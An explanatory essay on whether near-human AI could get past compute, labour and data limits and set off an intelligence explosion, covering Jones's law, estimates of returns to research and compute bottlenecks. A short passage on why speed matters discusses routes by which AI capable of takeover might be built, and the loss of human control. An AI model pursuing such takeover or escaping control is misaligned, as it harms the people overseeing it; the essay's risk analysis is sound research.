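# Could near-human AI overcome resource limits and trigger an intelligence explosion?

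## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems in the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some researchers hope or fear that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each improved system speeds up work on the next and this self-sustaining acceleration carries AI far past the human level. People have argued about this since the 1960s, and much of the argument is now about resources. AI research uses computing power, time, data, money and human labour, and none of these grows automatically when a machine gets better at research. Could AI that is nearly as good as human researchers overcome these resource limits, perhaps by finding a very different way to build AI that needs far less of everything?

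In December 2026, AI is already helping to develop more capable AI. It writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May. In November, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. AP cited an outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

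### How an AI system is made and improved

A modern AI system is a neural network, which combines an input with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce an output. The weights start out more or less random. In training, a computer runs trillions of words of text through the network, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training, on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, then turns the word-predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work on a problem for hours. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and a large language model is a network trained mostly on text.

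Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two broad ways developers can make the next system better. The first is to use more computing power, usually with more data. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The second is to find better algorithms, a term used loosely here for nearly everything except the hardware, including the network's structure, the training procedure, the methods for collecting good data, and the ordinary programs that let a model use tools.

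Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power a given capability requires, so it rises as algorithms improve. It doubles when the same result takes half the computing power. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. A laboratory can use such a gain to train an equally capable model with less computing power, or to train a stronger model with the usual amount. Efficiency gains therefore also raise the capability of the most advanced AI.

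Laboratories use computing power ("compute") in three ways that are often confused. Training compute makes the final model. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly on smaller models, before the laboratory commits a months-long training run to them. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers and increasingly for the laboratory's own research. In a laboratory staffed by AI, inference compute would determine how many researchers it has, experimental compute how many of their ideas they can test, and training compute how large a model they can build. An analysis of one kind may tell us little about the others. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) studies inference compute and says the results do not cover shortages of training or experimental compute.

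### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen before the end of the twentieth century.

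Good's premises are hard to dispute, but they don't justify the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, and that one can do the same in turn, the premises don't specify how much better each machine is, how long it takes to build, or what it costs. They therefore allow for endless improvement without an explosion. For example, the first redesign might add ten points on some scale of ability, the next five, and the next two and a half. If the gains kept halving, the machines would improve forever but never gain twenty points in total. Alternatively, every redesign might add ten points but take twice as long as the one before, so that progress kept slowing down.

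Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability results when a system applies its thinking to improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, had already argued that the key issue is a "proportionality thesis", on which a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good needed something like this thesis but did not argue for it.

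One reason to doubt that near-human AI would trigger an intelligence explosion is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. An idea can be discovered only once, and Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: deleting duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The next gains will probably take more work. A smarter researcher might find the harder ideas just as fast, but whether AI will get smarter quickly enough to keep up is an empirical question.

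### Resource dampening and near-human AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Good's explosion may fail because ideas get harder to find or because some necessary input limits the feedback loop. Resource dampening is the slowdown that occurs when computing power, time, data, money or human labour does not keep pace with AI's research ability. For example, a laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no new chips might have plenty of good ideas, but most would have to wait for computers to test them.

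The size of the effect depends on how much of the work has sped up. If writing code takes half the time of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, once Claude was producing far more code, human review became the new bottleneck. A large speed-up in engineering can similarly produce a much smaller speed-up in AI progress. Engineering is only part of research labour, as *My picture of the present in AI* notes, and labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress is in turn only one source of better AI.

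Human labour belongs on the list because near-human AI does most AI research tasks, but not all, about as well as skilled researchers, so some work still has to wait for a person. This would not happen with Good's machine, which is better than people at everything. In mid-2026 Anthropic described roughly this gap. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was still much weaker at choosing goals (which problems matter, which results to trust, when to give up on an approach). If people keep making those choices, their attention will limit how fast research can go, even if everything else speeds up.

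### What would count as a new paradigm

One way to overcome a resource shortage is to find a new paradigm that needs fewer resources. A new paradigm is a way of building AI so different that today's relation between resources and capability no longer holds, which is a much higher bar than inventing a clever new technique.

Correcting the balance between model size and data is an example of a better method within deep learning. Developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and by fixing this they got a better model for the same money. The network still learned through tiny adjustments over an enormous quantity of text, and a more capable model still required more compute and more data.

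A human physicist learns from a few shelves of books and some years of practice, and keeps learning at work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human learning takes about 100,000 times less computation than it would take to train the first AI at the level of top human experts. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about a system that did not exist. If someone found a way for machines to learn with that little computation, forecasts based on today's training runs would no longer apply, and a supply of chips that now looks like a tight limit might be more than enough.

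People also use "paradigm" more loosely. Anthropic counts the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models, among its "paradigm-shifting ideas", and notes that such ideas arrive years apart. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, but that other machines would design its successors, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a radically different way of learning could come suddenly. Even a new paradigm might not lead to an explosion, because its easy gains would also run out. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that restarting rapid progress "for a while" may require breaking out of the large-language-model paradigm.

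### Three outcomes to keep apart

Suppose human researchers need twelve months for each equal step in AI capability without AI help, and AI then takes over much of the work.

Progress may fizzle, even if AI speeds it up for a time. The next step might take nine months, the one after that twelve, and the one after that twenty, as ideas get harder to find and resources run short.

Progress may become much faster but stay bounded. If steps that used to take a year each took three months from now on, every year would bring four years of progress at the old pace. That would be an extraordinary change, but further improvements in AI would not raise the pace again.

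In an intelligence explosion, each gain in capability shortens the wait for the next, so that successive steps might take eight months, then four, two and one. This goes on long enough to carry capability far past the human level, though it too must stop somewhere. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, even where the equations give that result. If the steps keep shortening with no growth in chips or human researchers, this is called a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially sudden because progress wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

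Recursive self-improvement is compatible with all three, at least in Ord's broad sense, which ranges from AI that helps a little to AI that does everything. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This narrower usage makes it easy to assume that if AI builds AI, an intelligence explosion will follow. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, warns against this assumption because calling a system recursively self-improving does not imply that its improvement is unbounded.

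The three can look the same at the start. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each time the team drew the control rod out another six inches, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. When Fermi had the rod pulled out a further twelve inches, the count kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Someone watching only the counter could not have told early on whether the count would level off, but Fermi could, because he understood uranium and had done the calculation. As Yudkowsky admits, uranium is no evidence about AI, and nobody understands the improvement of AI as well as Fermi understood his pile. So if a laboratory's pace doubles, that does not settle much by itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), another survey, similarly argues that even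 if AI systems have become better at improving AI over a few generations, sustained acceleration does not follow.

### Why speed matters

Speed matters for catastrophic risk mainly because safety work takes time. Developers have to test a system, find its faults and correct them, and governments and the public have to work out a response. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. It would also mean bigger jumps between released models, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Safeguards could become inadequate within months. Faster progress also widens the leader's advantage. A three-month lead matters little when three months bring one modest upgrade, but if they bring several generations of AI, no one may be able to check the leader. Good saw part of the problem in 1965. He wrote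 that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit that condition, as an extract in Gizmodo points out.

Dangerous AI capabilities don't strictly require an intelligence explosion. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen ask when a developer could build AI capable of taking over, alone or with human allies, without first using AI to multiply the world's production of chips. They list several routes that involve no runaway loop. Automation might give research a one-time boost that is large enough. Ordinary progress might be fast at the critical point, or a big algorithmic advance might open up new easy gains. Some dangerous capabilities already exist. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important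 software in the first weeks of a defensive project, and an attacker with the same model could have looked for them too.

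## The feedback loop and the threshold it must pass

Good did not specify how much each improvement in AI would help with the next one. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion specify this with an equation from economics, which describes how fast technology improves when researchers build on earlier discoveries. The equation includes a number, r, that must exceed one if progress is to keep accelerating without more chips or more people. Some published estimates of r are above one and others are below it.

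### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. Applied to AI research, it is:

rate of improvement = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the current level of algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because people working at the same time run overlapping experiments and have to coordinate. If λ were 0.5, doubling the rate of progress would take four times as many researchers.

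The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a field with a constant number of researchers would increase its efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A rises, because earlier researchers already found the easy ideas. Economists find this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady growth in these industries has required ever more research effort.

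With a fixed workforce, growth slows. Technology kept growing anyway, according to Jones, because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. Human populations take decades to double, but a population of AI researchers could grow much faster.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI can do all the research people do. The supply of research labour is then the computing power that runs AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

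L = C · A

If a better algorithm halves the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The idea is fairly old. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 made the same substitution in models where AI labour improved computer chips. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

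growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only the last exponent matters. As A increases, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

This r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought illustrates it with a single AI that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair will finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they will need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes four, and each later doubling also takes twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes two months. So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find,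 provided each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, while r below always means the ratio λ/β. Both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values generally differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

### What r does to the pace

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r is 1.25. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If β is 1.25 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 19% more time than the last.

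These seemingly modest percentages compound. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. Forethought's rough guess is a month or two once AI research is fully automated and a developer can run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 months | 20 months | 13.7 years |

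In the column for r = 1.25, the total time stays below eight months for any number of doublings, so the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. The equation must stop describing reality before then, but it could still be useful if it held for the first ten or twenty doublings.

Early progress could be fast whether or not r passes the threshold. The first ten doublings take about eight months if r is 1.07 and about twelve if it is 0.95. Even an r of 0.7 would bring a roughly thirtyfold improvement within a year, which Forethought tentatively compares to the current yearly improvement in frontier AI from software, better chips and higher spending combined. A loop that eventually slows down could therefore still leave very little time for safety work.

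The pace does not depend on r alone. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.4, r would again be 1.25, but each doubling would take only 7% less time than the last.

Two simplifications are somewhat questionable. One is the assumption that the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of A. Under this power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this need not happen under other equations. If the rate is proportional to A · log A, for instance, growth outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Forethought defends the power law by pointing to technologies such as transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This evidence is indirect because it concerns production rather than research, and Forethought admits that a mistake here could overturn its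 analysis.

The other simplification is that A measures efficiency, so growth in A produces more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. But it is a lower bound only if extra copies are useful. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore adds a separate condition on the share of research tasks AI can do.

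### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r, because Jones's law applies to human researchers too. Suppose that efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while the research workforce also grew. The gain from extra researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives:

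r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

These are continuous growth rates, calculated by taking logarithms. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples but research input only doubles, r is about 1.6.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied Jones's law to computer chess in 2024. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, drew on several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden drew on computer vision for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), which simulates software progress with computing power held constant. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers vision and language models. The table gives their results, most of which Tadepalli collected, and two estimates from 2026.

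| Source | Data on efficiency | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several fields, adjusted upwards | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
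| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training of language models | about 1 | none given |

Eth and Davidson's range is partly a judgement. Their data included estimates of r of 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They also got an estimate of 4 by dividing the typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms of all kinds by a 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates. They warned that this estimate was especially uncertain. They then allowed for gains that measures of training efficiency miss. Better ways of using a trained model might double r, and so might improvements in what AI can do at all. These adjustments are reasonable, but nobody has measured them.

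Only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, so they deserve more weight than chess. But the seven estimates in the table are not independent, since several share the same data and all depend on a choice of what to count as research.

The choice of research input can affect r more than anything else. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at frontier laboratories grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. But the same paper reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise r to about 4.4. If one instead counts the computing power used for experiments as a research input, r falls to 0.8. Neither headcount is obviously right, because laboratories also learn from research published elsewhere, while many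 people in the wider sector contribute nothing to frontier models.

The formula also assumes steady growth, and the available data cover different periods. Tadepalli's staffing figures start in late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. The steady-growth assumption looks worse in 2026, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but leave it out of their calculation, partly because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024. If research input is now growing much faster, efficiency must also grow much faster for r to stay the same.

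Computing power also grew throughout the period behind these estimates, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips to run experiments on. Eth and Davidson lower their range to 0.5–2 for a world in which hardware stops growing, and this range is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. One experiment, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but it could separate the effect of labour from that of computing power, which historical trends cannot do.

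### How fast efficiency is rising

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the numerator in the formula for r, and researchers disagree widely about it. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

The standard estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Their 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the later training that has become increasingly important.

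*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures, a threefold yearly gain that Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of openly available models and a fourfold gain suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement provides less support than it appears to, because Ho's team measured the resources needed to train models, Gundlach's measured the cost of running them, and Amodei was guessing.

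Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency tend to be higher when they cover more of the development process. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues put the gain at 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability and puts it at about sixfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho's later estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold. If research input triples each year, a threefold gain in efficiency implies an r of 1, a sixfold gain 1.6, and a tenfold gain 2.1. Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about which improvements to include.

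MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an even higher gain in training efficiency, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute up to that point. This measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, since a developer can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's answers. An AI that had to find the next improvement itself would lack those advantages.

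Some evidence points the other way. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, because much of the gain appears only at large scale.

Falling prices can also make algorithms seem to improve faster than they do. Tadepalli cites *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, in which the price of a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Putting even the lowest of these figures into the formula for r, with research input tripling, gives 2. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware and suppliers' pricing decisions. Developers can also use more computation in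 training to get a model that needs less to run, though cutting the computation per answer tenfold may require ten to a hundred times more in training. None of this would help a laboratory that had to improve its AI with a fixed stock of chips. After removing the effect of hardware and looking only at open models, Gundlach's team found a gain of only about threefold a year.

### Are the growth assumptions too strong?

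In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence but sees little support for the claim that self-improving AI will then accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to require extraordinary evidence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, physical resources run short, and a single process that is hard to speed up can hold back everything else. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings and the accuracy of weather forecasts. He claims only that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible.

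Thorstad is right about some of the earlier arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for rapid growth by assuming that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Estimates of r include the correction he asks for, since they divide progress by the growth in effort.

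However, that correction can also count against the sceptic. In Thorstad's own example of declining research productivity, computer chips, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings, while effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That puts r at around 5. Forethought cites similar figures of 5 to 7, though it suspects they are somewhat too high. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, which every model here already assumes. To rule out acceleration, he would need to show that β exceeds λ, and the estimates for AI software do not show that.

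Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the choice of scale. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites advocates to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and the time horizon is now a plausible candidate. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, finds that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. It measures performance on software and research tasks rather than general intelligence, and it rose while training compute was also growing four- to fivefold a year. Still, it seems closer to the ability that matters for the feedback loop than weather forecasting does.

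Thorstad's strongest argument is about how long rapid growth can last. David Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis by noting how much more Alan Turing achieved in designing computers than an average person would have. Thorstad answers that we can infer little about later growth from one observation at the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The same objection applies to estimates of r. An average over the past decade is decent evidence about the next few doublings of efficiency, but much weaker evidence about the twentieth. r must also eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given amount of hardware can support.

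Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years world population grew faster as it got larger, a pattern that leads to infinity in finite time. Thorstad recounts that a well-known 1960 model projected that population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations expects the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Accelerating growth therefore has more precedent than Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence suggests, but a good fit to past data did not show when it would end.

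His objection about bottlenecks is harder to test with estimates of r, because the model leaves most bottlenecks out. It sets L equal to C · A, which assumes that AI can do every research task and that doubling the number of AI researchers helps as much as doubling the number of human ones. It also treats research labour as the only input that limits progress. If AI researchers have to wait for experiments, efficiency may grow slowly even if the estimated r is well above one.

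## Computing power for experiments

AI research proceeds largely by trial and error. To find out whether a new training procedure works better, researchers have to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. They can rarely tell by reasoning alone, because an idea may work only with the right settings, or may help a small model but not a large one. Each test occupies chips for hours, days or weeks, and automated researchers would have to share those chips.

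Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The calculation assumes that running expert-level AI would take no more computing power than running today's models.

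These researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development, including training. At $2 an hour, this would rent about 285,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If three thousand human researchers shared them, each would have 95 chips. A million AI researchers would have little more than a quarter of a chip each, enough to run a month-long experiment on a single chip only three or four times a year. OpenAI has far more computing power now, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. But even ten times as many chips would give each of the million AI researchers only about three. The AI researchers also run on chips, so having more of them could leave fewer chips for experiments.

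### Where the research compute goes

OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its $5 billion on the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI took the $5 billion total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of chips, the length of the runs and rental prices. The total is somewhat uncertain because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

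*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent more than twenty times as much as either. The rest paid for experiments, but also for artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably made up a larger share of actual computation than of spending.

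Direct measurements also show that much of the computing power used to develop language models goes to work before the final runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in this development, reports that such work took 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%, not counting data generation. An earlier study put the share at about half. Most of this computing power goes to a few big runs. In the development of the speech model Moshi, the most demanding 13% of runs used 89% of the computing power, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). The 42% of runs that took less than one chip-day used almost none.

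Laboratories clearly value experiments highly with their present mix of researchers and chips. But we can't infer from their spending how much faster they would progress with a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity formula. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

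speed of progress = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. Both are measured relative to today, so K, L and the speed all start at 1. The weight α (alpha) reflects how much compute matters today compared with labour, and Davidson sets it at one half.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if σ is below one, meaning ρ is negative, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

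Suppose ρ is −0.2, so σ is about 0.83, and the number of chips stays fixed. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero. The expression in brackets then approaches 0.5, and raising 0.5 to the power of −5 gives 32. Research could therefore go at most 32 times as fast as today, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers.

The next table gives the speed of progress for three values of ρ, with fixed chips and equal weights.

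| Research labour, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No cap |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other fields range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a study of American manufacturing, with an elasticity of 0.7, to argue that a software-driven acceleration could soon stall. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a cap of about six.

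Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, and that within this range compute would make little difference early in an explosion. That seems too optimistic, because with a thousand times as much labour, progress is only a third as fast at −0.2 as at 0.

Still, a 32-fold cap would allow enormous progress. If ideas didn't get harder to find, one year would bring 32 years of progress at the current pace. But they do get harder to find, so this speed would not last. Suppose that efficiency now triples every year and that β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. If research immediately sped up 32-fold, efficiency would rise about 36-fold in the first year, more than three years of normal gains, but only double in the second. With a sixfold cap, the first year would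 bring about a sevenfold gain. So a compute bottleneck could prevent an intelligence explosion and still allow a very disruptive year.

### What AI companies' choices suggest

All these values of ρ are guesses or come from other industries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for frontier AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024.

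Whitfill and Wu's method relies on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The elasticity is the percentage change in compute per employee that goes with a 1% change in the relative price. They estimated it with a regression that accounts for lasting differences between the companies.

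Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour should be able to replace compute fairly easily.

However, the size of the best models was growing at the same time. If researchers have to test ideas at close to that size, each experiment requires more computation every year. Whitfill and Wu measured the number of these near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable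 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above one, progress can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips if r, the return to research, exceeds one. If the elasticity is below one, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But with a negative β, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

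One reason to prefer the version with near-frontier experiments is that accounting for training compute completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if plain compute were the right measure. But this version depends more on the study's weakest data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company and in every year, based on one press report about how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

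Epoch AI's later breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs in 2024. The regression would absorb a wrong ratio if it stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort both estimates. The rise in measured development work from about half to 82% suggests that the ratio may well change.

The elasticity of 2.58 isn't very secure either. With a different method of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89, below the threshold of one, although Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave results qualitatively similar to the main ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu make a good case that the answer depends on how large experiments must be, but they provide little evidence about the elasticity itself.

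### Could AI researchers manage with less compute?

Davidson doubts that estimates from the wider economy tell us much about AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the table above, doubling labour raises the speed by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if ρ is zero, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. With a million times as much labour, the speed rises 5.6-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. Davidson's argument is a good reason to distrust the sceptics' low caps, but it is not evidence that ρ is close to zero.

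He also notes that economists find higher values over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms cannot use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be true of planning and programming, but testing a new way of doing research may require more experiments.

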